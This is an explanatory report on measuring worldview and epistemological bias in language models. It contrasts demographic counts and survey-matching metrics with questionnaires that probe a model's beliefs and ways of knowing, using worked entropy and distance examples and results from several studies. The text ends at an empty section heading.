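# Measuring Worldview and Epistemological Bias in Language Models

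## What worldviews and epistemic frameworks are

People use large language models, computer programs that write text in reply to requests, to look things up, get explanations and ask for advice. The replies rest on assumptions that nobody asked about. Advice on how to treat a thief depends on a view about whether people can change, and an account of an epidemic depends on a view about whose claims about disease can be trusted. Research on bias in these systems has mostly examined whether groups of people, such as men and women, nationalities or political camps, appear in fair proportion. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) adds the question of what knowledge and which ways of knowing a model makes available to its users. Psychology and philosophy provide two terms for describing and measuring such differences, worldview and epistemic framework.

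### Worldviews

A worldview is a set of basic beliefs about what exists, what people are like, how things happen and what matters. Scholars apply the word to whole traditions, such as Islam or atheism, and to individuals. In *Dimensions of the Relationship between the Individual and Her Unique Worldview Construction*, Eidhamar (2021) points out that many people build their own worldview from several traditions, so a person's religion is a poor guide to their other beliefs.

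In 2004, the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera reviewed hundreds of articles and several books on worldviews and organized what he found into one scheme. His definition of a worldview covers what is, what ought to be, and "what can be known or done in the world" (quoted in Integral Leadership Review's *A Summary of “The Psychology of Worldviews”*). Each dimension in the scheme is a question on which people differ, and each position is a possible answer. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) base a questionnaire for models on this scheme and arrange 42 dimensions under seven themes.

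| Theme | Number of dimensions | One dimension and its positions |
|---|---|---|
| Human nature | 3 | Mutability: changeable or permanent |
| Will | 3 | Agency: free will or determinism |
| Cognition | 2 | Knowledge: authority, tradition, senses, rationality, science, intuition, divination, revelation, or no genuine knowledge at all |
| Truth | 3 | Scope: universal or relative |
| Behaviour | 9 | Moral source: human or transcendent |
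| Relations with others | 11 | Relation to group: individualism or collectivism |
| World and life | 11 | Ontology: spiritualism or materialism |

Someone who thinks human nature is essentially fixed once formed takes the position "permanent" on mutability. Someone who trusts what a culture has handed down accepts "tradition" on knowledge. Someone who would put the community's welfare before one member's rights when the two conflict takes the position "collectivism" on relation to group. Positions like these affect ordinary advice. Lopez-Sola and colleagues imagine two equally helpful and harmless models, one of which treats people as basically good and the other as basically selfish. When a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who behaved unfairly, one model may encourage forgiveness and the other caution, possibly without either mentioning human nature.

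The scheme has limits that affect measurement. Many of its positions are compatible with each other. A person can trust both science and revelation, for example, so a question that forces a choice between them will misrepresent that person's views. Koltko-Rivera also held that no theory of worldviews can cover every belief, and noted that such theories partly reflect their creators' worldviews. Even listing "science" and "divination" as separate options divides knowledge in a way that some respondents would not recognise.

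Psychologists also study a narrower set of beliefs called primals, which are about the world as a whole, for example that it is beautiful or that it is dangerous (Clifton, Baker, Park et al., 2019, *Primal World Beliefs*). A belief about the purpose of sexual activity is part of a worldview but is not a primal, because it concerns one topic within the world.

### Epistemic frameworks

An epistemic framework is the set of standards by which something counts as known. Philosophers use related terms, such as "epistemic system", which Boghossian (2007) uses in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism* to mean a framework of principles about which information justifies which belief. Koltko-Rivera's scheme includes some of these standards under cognition, truth and explanation, but they deserve separate and more detailed treatment. An epistemic framework has four parts.

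Accepted sources are the ways a framework allows for gaining knowledge. Classical Indian philosophers debated them unusually explicitly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011) describes. The materialist Cārvāka school accepted only perception, while the Nyāya school also accepted inference, analogy and testimony. *Indigenous knowledge approach in maintaining a livelihood* reports that participants in group discussions in the Msinga villages of KwaZulu-Natal agreed that ancestors warn of a coming drought through diviners or an elder.

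Accepted evidence means the observations or statements that count for or against a claim, and how heavily they count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* recounts the dispute between Galileo, who argued from what he saw through a telescope, and Cardinal Bellarmine, who appealed to Scripture. People can also disagree about evidence when they accept the same sources of knowledge. An opponent of Galileo could trust naked-eye observation but reject the telescope. Frameworks also differ in what they count as evidence *against* a claim. *Integrating local indigenous knowledge to enhance risk reduction and adaptation strategies* quotes some villagers from Chirumhanzu district in Zimbabwe who had seen a rainmaking ritual fail to bring rain. They blamed elders for not passing on the procedure correctly, much as a chemist might blame a dirty flask before giving up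 a theory.

Categories are the groups people sort things into before explaining them. Someone who classes a drought as a punishment rather than a weather event will look for an offence. The distinction between natural and supernatural is itself a way of sorting things that a researcher may bring to a study.

Forms of reasoning are the accepted steps from evidence to conclusion, such as generalising from cases, deducing from a principle, arguing from precedent, or asking what purpose an event serves. Koltko-Rivera's dimension of explanation distinguishes four broad styles. Mechanism explains a thing by its underlying causes and their laws, organicism by how parts fit into a developing whole, contextualism by the particular history and circumstances, and formism by the type that the thing exemplifies. Forms of reasoning overlap with sources of knowledge. Indian authors list inference as a source,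 and the Cārvāka rejected it because an inference depends on a generalisation, which goes beyond anything a person has perceived.

Frameworks and values need to be measured separately because people who share values can explain the same event differently. Suppose two farmers in a dry district, Tendai and Rudo, are asked why the maize failed. Tendai consults the elders and a diviner, and notes that the rain stopped after the village skipped the rain ceremony. Tendai sees the drought as a punishment and reasons back from the harm to the offence that provoked it. Rudo reads a rain gauge and calls the district's crop adviser. Rudo sees the drought as weather, looks at the dates and amounts of rainfall, and estimates the drought's effect by comparing fields that had well water with fields that had none. Yet both want nobody in the village to go hungry and want households with grain to share it,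 so their answers to a questionnaire about values could be identical.

Farai accepts Rudo's rain gauge and comparison of fields as evidence, and agrees with Rudo about why the harvest failed. But they disagree about what people owe each other. Farai thinks that each household should live from its own reserves, and opposes the common grain store that Rudo proposes.

Field researchers have found disagreements like Tendai's and Rudo's within single communities. *Perception of climate change and its impact by smallholders in pastoral/agropastoral systems* reports that 45 percent of the Borana smallholders surveyed in southern Ethiopia gave a curse and supernatural forces as the primary cause of climate change. Another 33 percent acknowledged the change but did not connect it with any human activity except deforestation, and 6 percent were unsure or had no idea of the cause. One person may also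 combine different kinds of cause. *Ecological and cosmological coexistence thinking in a hypervariable environment* reports that in southwestern Madagascar, supernatural causes made up an average of 75 to 83 percent of the causes each informant listed, depending on which version of a story they heard. Sex, wealth and church attendance made no statistically significant difference, though with fewer than forty informants the test could have missed a modest one.

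A researcher can describe epistemic frameworks without holding that they are all equally good. Boghossian defines epistemic relativism as the view that information can justify a belief only relative to some epistemic system, and he argues against it. A researcher can record that a model accepts laboratory results and rejects divination without settling whether relativism is true.

### Bias and belief in a language model

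In measurement, bias means a systematic departure from a stated baseline, or standard of comparison, whereas in everyday speech it means unfairness or error. A departure is systematic if it keeps the same direction over many questions and repetitions, where random variation would cancel out. Suppose a model accepts tradition as a reliable source of knowledge in 30 of 100 replies. That is 30 percentage points below a population in which 60 percent accept it, but 20 points above a panel of scientists of whom 10 percent do. People dispute which baseline is right, but a claim of bias without a stated baseline has no definite meaning.

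Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a functional sense: a model believes something to the extent that treating it as holding that belief helps explain and predict what it does. An even weaker sense is enough for measurement. Saying that a model believes in free will then means only that it regularly gives answers that affirm free will, and leaves open whether anything in the model resembles human conviction.

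Those answers depend on how developers build the model. In pretraining, they train a neural network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts each next fragment of a word. The resulting base model continues any text it receives in a likely way. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. For its Llama 3.1 models, Meta trained the network on example replies, used a second network trained to imitate human ratings to help select good replies, and trained further on pairs of better and worse replies. An assistant's worldview may therefore reflect the text used in pretraining, the preferences used in post-training, or both. To separate these influences, a researcher has to question the base model as well.

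A model's answers can also depend on its system prompt, the instructions that the company or person running the model places before the conversation. A system prompt can be as short as "You are a philosopher." A result therefore applies to the model with the system prompt used in the test, or without one if none was used.

Chance also enters. At each step the model assigns a score zᵢ to every possible next fragment i, and the software usually draws one at random with probability

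pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring fragment almost certain, and a high one spreads the probability out. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different occasions, and one answer says little about the model. Researchers ask many times in separate conversations and report shares.

Many repetitions produce more text than people can comfortably read, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that sorts or scores other models' answers according to written instructions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini instead of the larger GPT-4.1 to classify replies to dangerous requests as safe or unsafe. On 5,450 replies, the agreement between the two judges was κ = 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is high, but two models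 can make the same mistake, and recognizing a dangerous reply is probably easier than deciding whether an explanation is mechanistic or contextual.

### Entropy as a measure of spread

Once a judge or a human coder has sorted the replies into categories, a researcher may want one number for how widely they spread. The usual choice is entropy. With K categories, and with pₖ for the share of replies in category k,

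H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty category contributes zero. H is zero when all replies fall into one category. It reaches its maximum, ln K, when every category has the same share. Dividing by that maximum gives normalised entropy, H / ln K, which always lies between 0 and 1.

If a model explains the failed harvest 100 times, and 70 replies attribute it to the weather, ten to the soil, ten to pests and ten to the displeasure of ancestors, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The weather contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ 0.250 to the entropy, and each of the other causes contributes −0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.230, so H ≈ 0.94. Dividing by the maximum for four causes, ln 4 ≈ 1.386, gives a normalised value of about 0.68.

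The number depends on the researcher's earlier decisions. If the coders merge weather, soil and pests into one category of natural causes, the shares become 0.9 and 0.1, and normalised entropy drops to about 0.47 for the same replies. If they add a fifth category that no reply falls into, H stays at 0.94 but its normalised value falls to 0.58. Small samples also distort the result. Even if the model blames ancestors one time in ten, there is a 35 percent chance that none of ten replies will do so. Entropy also doesn't depend on which category is largest. A model that blamed ancestors in 70 replies, and weather, soil and pests in ten each, would also score 0.68.

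## What demographic counts measure and what they leave out

A demographic representation analysis scores a model by which population groups appear in its outputs, or by which groups' survey answers its own answers match. Counting groups requires only the outputs and a way to label the people in them, while matching answers also requires a survey of real people. A model can do well on both tests even if it explains everything in the same way.

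### Counting the people in a model's answers

Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, counted the people a model named when asked for examples of people in a profession. They put 105 professions into templates such as "Can you name some CEOs?" and sent the requests to Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model. Software then picked out the people in each reply and looked up their gender and ethnicity in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people and things.

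For each reply y, the researchers worked out the share pₐ(y) of people with each value a of an attribute such as gender. They averaged the entropy over the whole set of replies Y:

entropy = −(1/|Y|) Σ_y Σₐ pₐ(y) log₂ pₐ(y).

This is ordinary, unnormalised entropy, measured in bits because the logarithm has base 2. They also reported the max-gap, the largest share minus the smallest. With the categories male, female and other, a reply that lists Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs has a gender entropy of 0 and a max-gap of 1. A reply with two men and two women has an entropy of 1 bit and a max-gap of 0.5.

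Flan-PaLM averaged 0.02 bits of entropy for gender and 0.04 for ethnicity, which is close to no diversity. This is partly because only 26 percent of the requests produced any names, and a reply without names (such as a bare "Yes") counted as having zero entropy. Among the replies that named people, average ethnic entropy must have been about 0.04 / 0.26 ≈ 0.15 bits, which is still very low. The researchers then had the model criticise its own replies for lack of diversity, rewrite them and vote on the best version. In the most successful variant, entropy rose to 0.49 bits for gender and 1.08 for ethnicity.

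Counts can also be compared with the real population rather than with an even split, as in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025). The study asked four models for profiles of people that included their politics, religion, sexual orientation, class and occupation. Some prompts stated the person's group, such as "Hispanic male", and others only hinted at it with a name such as Jose. The study defines deviation bias as a gap between generated and real-world shares, and stereotype bias as a consistent association between a group and a trait.

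A count can depend heavily on how the researcher indicates a person's group in the prompt. When the prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that the person was Asian, 98 percent of the profiles (49 of 50) were Buddhist. When the prompt gave only an Asian-sounding name, 20 percent were. When the prompt stated that the person was White, every profile was Christian. With names meant to suggest a White person, 4 percent were Christian and 80 percent were Jewish.

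### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

In the other method, a researcher gives a model a multiple-choice survey question and records the probability the model assigns to each option. The researcher then compares those probabilities with the shares of real respondents who chose each option.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a dataset for this purpose called GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 questions from two cross-national polls, the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For a model m, a country c and n questions, they defined similarity as

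S(m, c) = (1/n) Σ_q [1 − D(P_m(q), P_c(q))],

where P_m(q) and P_c(q) are the model's and the country's distributions over the options of question q. D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. If option i has probability aᵢ in one distribution and bᵢ in the other, and rᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2, then

D = √[½ Σᵢ aᵢ log₂(aᵢ/rᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ bᵢ log₂(bᵢ/rᵢ)].

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

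One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model, an assistant made by Anthropic, gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.08 percent of Russians chose it. If we count everyone else as choosing democracy, the model's distance is about 0.45 from the Americans and 0.78 from the Russians. Similarity is one minus the distance, so on this question the model scores about 0.55 with the United States and 0.22 with Russia. Across all questions, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

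*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) does the same for groups within the United States. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from Pew polls and the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. The paper uses the Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen-Shannon distance because survey options often have an order. Suppose every respondent answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". The Jensen-Shannon distance is 1 for both models. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the probability has to move along the scale. The resulting similarity scores, where 1 is a perfect match, are 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second.

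Survey matching can also help locate the source of a bias. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models came closest to the opinions of moderate and lower-income Americans, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated Americans. The researchers meant their measures to help people understand models and warned against using them as a benchmark to optimise, since a model that perfectly matched human opinion would also reproduce human prejudices.

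### Many groups, one framework

Suppose a model writes ten short profiles of people who treat illness, two from each of five regions of the world. A nurse in Lagos prescribes an antibiotic for an infection. A herbalist in Oaxaca gives patients a tea whose leaves, according to the profile, contain a compound that kills bacteria. A healer in Bihar recommends rest because it helps the immune system. The other seven profiles also describe illness and recovery in biomedical terms.

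Each region has a share of 0.2, so the entropy over regions is −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ 1.609. This equals ln 5, the maximum for five categories, so normalised entropy is 1. Suppose coders then sort the explanations into four categories: biomedical causes, an imbalance in the body, spirits or ancestors, and broken relations with other people. All ten profiles fall into one category, so entropy and normalised entropy (0 / ln 4) are both 0. The ten profiles therefore get the highest possible score for regions and the lowest for explanations.

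The coders could give the model a score of 0 only because their scheme included explanations that the model never gave. If they had listed only the explanations they found, there would have been one category, the maximum entropy would have been ln 1 = 0, and the normalised score would have been undefined. Whether a score of 0 is a fault depends on the question. Someone who asks which drug treats malaria needs the name of the drug, and three other theories of fever would be a distraction. But someone who asks how healers around the world understand illness would get a false picture from a single explanation.

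The politics of the generated profiles in Wang, Brignac and colleagues' study followed a similar pattern. GPT-4o-mini made nearly 100 percent of people liberal, whether their names suggested that they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. A test for equal treatment of racial groups would detect almost no disparity, even though real members of those groups do not all share one outlook.

Kirsten and colleagues distinguish two properties that are often both called "diversity". Group diversity concerns which people, communities or viewpoints a model represents. Epistemic diversity, as they define it, is the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model makes available. They place research on demographic, cultural and political balance under group diversity, because all of it starts from groups the researcher has already defined.

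They imagine three groups that each possess different pieces of knowledge to show that group diversity does not guarantee epistemic diversity. A model that gives users only one piece from each group may pass common fairness tests while omitting most of the available knowledge. The ten healers are a more extreme case because they all offer the same kind of explanation, whereas the pieces in the three-group example at least differ from each other. Epistemic diversity can also occur without group diversity, as when a model gives several different proofs that there are infinitely many primes, a question on which no group needs representing.

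A developer can therefore raise a demographic score without widening the range of explanations. When Flan-PaLM rewrote its lists of chief executives, the measured improvement was in who appeared on them. Lahoti and colleagues state that they studied only demographic diversity. Their automatic measures did not carry over to requests about favourite cities, music or books, so they had to rely on human raters for those.

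Survey matching has the same gap, because most survey questions are about what people think and few are about how they know it. The European Social Survey asks whether climate change is caused by natural processes, human activity or both. A climatologist may choose human activity because of measurements of carbon dioxide. Tendai, the farmer who sees drought as punishment for a skipped ceremony, could choose it too, because skipping a ceremony is a human activity. The options also have no obvious place for a curse, the explanation many of the Borana smallholders in Ethiopia gave. Tests of a model's ontology, the kinds of things its answers treat as real, deal with mismatches like this one.

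### Variation inside groups

Comparing a model with "Russians" or "women" requires one distribution or one average for each group. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that country averages hide significant differences of opinion within a country. A large European study gives some idea of how much these averages hide.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to the European Social Survey. They asked ten commercial models the same questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, and took each model's most frequent answer. For a person p, a model m and a question q with |R_q| possible answers, their alignment score is

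A(p, m, q) = 1 − |a(p, q) − a(m, q)| / |R_q|,

where a(p, q) and a(m, q) are the positions of the two answers on the scale. Averaging over questions gives one score for each pair of person and model. The researchers then tested how well a person's country and other characteristics predicted that score. They reported R², the share of the variation between people that the prediction accounts for. If country explained 100 percent, everyone in Sweden would agree with a given model to the same degree.

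Country alone explained 7.3 percent of the variation in people's agreement with Mistral's large model and 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. For the other eight models, it explained between 15 and 22 percent. Adding 15 more characteristics, including education, income, religion and age, raised the share to at most 42.8 percent, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

Part of that unexplained variation is noise, since people answer surveys hastily or change their minds. The score also measures agreement with a model rather than what a person believes, so two people can get the same score when one is much more religious than the model and the other much less. A model can also score well by choosing the midpoint of a scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model tended to do this, and they had the two highest average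 scores on the questions that all the models answered.

When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had a similar mix of education, income and so on, the differences between countries hardly shrank, so the study does not show that countries are unimportant. The researchers describe an unsettled debate about how much countries matter, in which Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues defended nations in 2021 as powerful cultural units. How much country explained also depended on the questions. For six of the ten models, it explained much less on 21 questions about abstract personal values than on the full set, which included topics such as gay rights and the European Union. The survey was not designed to measure epistemic frameworks, so nobody can assume that they follow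 either pattern.

Models add to the problem by making groups look more uniform than they are. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 percent and "morally acceptable" 0.5 percent. Among actual Russian respondents, about 31 percent chose "morally unacceptable" and 42.1 percent chose "morally acceptable". The model had stereotyped Russians as conservative, and its answer referred to Orthodox morality. When the prompt didn't mention Russia, the model erred in the other direction, giving "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent.

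Santurkar and colleagues found a related pattern in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. It typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, and its answers were close to the most common view among liberals and moderates. On a test that compared only the most popular answers, it would have scored as highly representative of Democrats, even though its answers left out Democrats who disagreed with the majority of their party.

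The same flattening appears in free text. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) reports that answers from four models varied less than those of real group members on nearly every measure. Models answering as non-binary people often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, as though all non-binary people used "they", but one real participant used both "he" and "they". The loss of variety can also differ between groups. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), self-descriptions that models wrote for non-binary characters were significantly less varied in meaning, while those for men were among the most varied.

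### Links between answers

A model could reproduce the full spread of answers to each question and still misrepresent how people think. For example, a researcher might ask everyone in two villages of 100 people each whether an elder's warning is good evidence of a coming drought, and whether a drought can be a punishment. In the first village, the same 50 people say yes to both questions. In the second, 50 people say yes only to the first question, and the other 50 say yes only to the second. Each question gets 50 percent yes in both villages, but the correlation between the answers is +1 in the first village and −1 in the second.

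Suppose a model answers each question separately and says yes half the time. Its similarity to both villages is 1, because the formula compares answers one question at a time and averages the results. But the correlation between its answers is about 0, which is true of neither village. This matters for epistemic frameworks because people use their standards together. If we know only that half of a village trusts elders and half believes in punishment, we can't tell whether anyone reasons from one to the other.

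Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce such links. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. They tried two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer like each group. The first, persona prompting, instructs the model to answer as a member of the group. The second, OpinionGPT, is a set of versions of the model that other researchers had trained further on posts from Reddit forums where members of a given group answer questions. Each version answered every question 500 times.

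On single questions, the extra training brought OpinionGPT closer than the unmodified model to the real answers of all ten groups, and closer than persona prompting did for eight of them.

To examine the links, the researchers took each group's average answer to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose options had no order. They then calculated the correlation between every pair of remaining questions across the ten groups, which produced one list of correlations for the humans and one for each method. They correlated these lists with each other. A value of 1 would mean that the same pairs of questions go together in the model as in the human data.

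| Comparison with the human pattern | Between questions | Between 12 broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human averages shuffled at random | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods did somewhat better than chance on questions, but both were far below the human ceiling. OpinionGPT had been closer on individual questions but did worse on the links by this measure. On a second measure, the typical size of the error in each correlation, OpinionGPT was slightly ahead for questions, so the evidence that both methods fall short is stronger than the evidence for ranking one above the other.

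The design limits what the result can show about worldviews. Each correlation is based on only ten group averages, and the groups overlap, since many of the Germans are also women or liberals. The correlations describe how these averages vary together, which may differ from how one person's beliefs fit together. Williams and colleagues could not test how answers fit together within a single respondent because each answer came from a separate conversation. They suggest having a model complete a whole survey in sequence, with its earlier answers in view, as a human respondent does. They also tested only one small model, and a larger one might do better. Still, the study shows that a model can match people more closely on individual questions without matching them more closely on how the answers are related.

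### The case for counting

Counting is still useful because it takes little effort and other people can check it. Anyone can recount the women in a list of chief executives, whereas two careful readers may disagree about whether a herbalist's explanation is biomedical. Lahoti and colleagues found that their automatic scores correlated with human judgements of diversity. They also admit that knowledge graphs cover some groups poorly and can contain outdated facts, but an auditor can find and correct these errors.

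Counting also detects real harms. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examined stories that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote about Indian birth rituals. In every state studied, characters from the General castes, those outside the official categories of disadvantaged groups, were significantly more common in the stories than in the population. Even with prompts designed to bring out more variety, their share of characters in Uttar Pradesh exceeded their share of the population by 43 percentage points. A measure of explanations could miss this completely, because the stories might describe many different beliefs about birth and still leave out most of the people who hold them.

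In some uses, the demographic group itself matters. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a check on models that predict how individuals vote. The check compares each racial or ethnic group's predicted vote share with the share its members reported. One reason the paper gives for grouping voters this way is that fair representation is a central concern in electoral law. A model that predicts a minority's votes wrongly fails to represent that group fairly, even if it offers a wide range of explanations.

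A deeper defence of demographic counts comes from standpoint epistemology, the view that social position shapes what people can know. Kirsten and colleagues trace it to the feminist philosopher Sandra Harding and the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, and summarise it as the claim that different positions can reveal different aspects of a subject. A doctor may know why a drug works, while a patient who has to walk for a day to reach the clinic knows why people stop taking it. If knowledge depends on position, leaving out a group also leaves out what its members know, so a demographic count is also a rough test of epistemic diversity.

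The argument is strong when it concerns who contributes to a model or an evaluation. Patients from remote villages are likely to notice missing answers that urban doctors would not think of, so a researcher listing possible explanations has good reason to recruit both. The argument is much weaker as a defence of counting characters in generated text by demographic group. Making a character a midwife in the Andes does not ensure that her profile reflects a midwife's experience. The model may have taken the rest of the profile from a medical textbook, as it did for the herbalist in Oaxaca.

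The argument also becomes risky when an evaluator assumes that people's social position determines their beliefs. Many standpoint theorists reject that assumption. They hold that people reach a standpoint by reflecting on their situation, often with others, and do not acquire it automatically by belonging to a group. If an evaluator gives credit only when each region's healers use a "traditional" explanation from that region, a model could earn full marks by giving all healers from one region the same belief, much as GPT-4o-mini portrayed nearly every Asian person as Buddhist.

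Entropy would not expose the trick. With five regions, five explanations and two healers for each, normalised entropy is 1 for regions and 1 for explanations. The problem shows up only in the entropy of explanations within each region, averaged over the regions:

H(E | R) = Σᵣ pᵣ H(E | R = r),

where pᵣ is the share of profiles from region r. Here it is 0, because knowing where a healer lives is enough to know what the healer believes. Real regions are not like that, and Bihar has both hospital doctors and practitioners of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. To find out whether a model's explanations depend on a speaker's identity, an evaluator has to vary identity and framework independently.

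## Giving language models worldview questionnaires

A worldview questionnaire measures what respondents believe to be true, rather than which groups they belong to. Psychologists have already written and tested such questionnaires for people, so researchers can give them to language models and compare the answers with human ones. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave two of these questionnaires to eight models from six companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B.

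### The Primals Inventory

The shorter of their two questionnaires, the Primals Inventory, measures beliefs about the world as a whole, called primals. Its 18 statements form three separate scales. Six statements are about whether the world is safe, seven about whether it is enticing (full of things worth exploring), and five about whether it is alive, meaning that events happen on purpose rather than mechanically. A fourth scale, Good, combines 15 of the 18 statements.

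The researchers sent each statement in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The model had to reply with one of six phrases, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and software converted the phrase into a number from 0 to 5. Seven statements are reverse-worded, so agreeing with them lowers the score. One example is "On the whole, the world is a dangerous place", which belongs to the Safe scale. For these seven, the software replaced an answer a with 5 − a. It then averaged the numbers for each scale. The researchers gave each model the whole inventory ten times.

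The human norms come from 5,171 adults.

| Scale | Human mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Enticing | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| Good | 3.35 | 0.73 |
| Alive | 3.01 | 1.15 |
| Safe | 2.88 | 0.91 |

To compare a model with these people, a researcher subtracts the human mean from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation. A model that averaged 2.0 on Safe would get a standardized score of (2.0 − 2.88) / 0.91 ≈ −0.97, about one standard deviation below the human mean.

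As a group, the eight models scored below the human mean on all four scales. The gap was largest for Alive and smallest for Enticing, where every model had its highest score. Claude Opus 5 came close to the human mean on Good, Safe and Enticing, while GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest scores on Good and Safe. The models differed less from each other than people do.

The models' scores don't follow the pattern that hedging would produce. A model that chose "slightly agree" and "slightly disagree" equally often would average 2.5, the midpoint. All four human means are above that, so the model would score below people on every scale without having a negative view of anything. But the gap would be largest on Enticing, where people score highest, and that is where the actual gap was smallest. The models' low scores on Alive are also evidence against their having agreed with every statement. A model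 that always answered "agree" would score 3.4 on Alive, where only one of five statements is reversed, and exactly 2.5 on Safe, where half are.

The low scores on Alive have another possible explanation. Two of its five statements are about the respondent. One is "The universe needs me for something important", and the other is about events happening to help "me". An assistant trained to play down its own importance might reject both, regardless of how it would answer questions about purpose in the universe.

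The 5,171 adults in the comparison group chose to take part, and most were English speakers living in the United States. The result therefore shows how eight models differ from these volunteers, and other populations may see the world differently.

### Before and after post-training

To find out where the gap comes from, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the inventory to the base model Llama 3.1 70B and to the assistant Meta made from it. A base model only continues text, so they presented each statement as part of an exchange between a user and an assistant. The base model's answers varied more from run to run, and they ran it twenty times instead of ten.

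The base model's scores fell inside the human range on three of the scales and slightly below it on the fourth, Enticing. The post-trained model scored significantly lower than the base model on Good, Safe and Alive, which put it below the human range and close to the other eight models, but the two did not differ on Enticing. The researchers suggest that a model trained to expect harm in all sorts of requests may come to represent the world as less safe and less good. They also cite a 2026 study by Junsol Kim and colleagues, who disabled the part of smaller Llama and Gemma models that produces refusals and found that the models' answers to belief surveys moved closer to human answers.

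The evidence that post-training lowered the scores is stronger than the evidence that the base model had a human outlook. If the human range means one standard deviation either side of the mean, as in the study's charts, it runs from 1.97 to 3.79 on Safe and from 1.86 to 4.16 on Alive. A model that picked its answers at random would average 2.5 on every scale, which is inside both ranges and just below the range for Good, which starts at 2.62. So a base model with no consistent view could have produced nearly the same result. Post-training may have made an existing outlook more negative or given the model a definite outlook for the first time.

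The test also covers only one pair of models. Meta's post-training included both helpfulness and safety training, so comparing the models before and after it cannot separate the effects of the two. Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose repeating the test on a model whose developers release a copy after each stage of training.

### Forty-two questions about worldview

The longer questionnaire turns Koltko-Rivera's scheme into 42 questions with 119 possible positions. Some questions require one answer and others allow several. The model answered each question and gave a brief reason. The researchers shuffled the options every time, since models can favour whichever option comes first, and again ran everything ten times. A position's endorsement rate is the share of runs in which the model chose it. No human norms exist for this questionnaire, so it can be used to compare models with each other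 but not with people.

The models were unanimous on 53 of the 119 positions, meaning that either every model chose the position in every run or none ever did. They agreed that biology and environment both shape human nature, that people are equal and interdependent, that social and political systems are unjust, that humanity should live in harmony with nature, and that life is worthwhile on balance.

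The count of 53 somewhat overstates the agreement. When all models give the same answer to a two-option question, the count goes up by two, once for the option they all chose and once for the option they all avoided. Some options are also worded so that few respondents would pick them. For example, in a question about how to regard people with fundamentally different values, the only alternative to tolerating them is that they "are to be punished or changed".

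The models disagreed most about five positions:

- morality has a source beyond the human;
- the group's interests should come before the individual's;
- tradition is a reliable source of knowledge;
- explaining something means finding its causal mechanism;
- prayer, ritual or magic can change the world.

Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, put the group first. Two models are too few to show that country of origin is the reason. The positions on tradition and mechanism are about knowledge, so models that agree on human equality and social injustice can still differ in their epistemic frameworks.

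### How prompts and conversations move the answers

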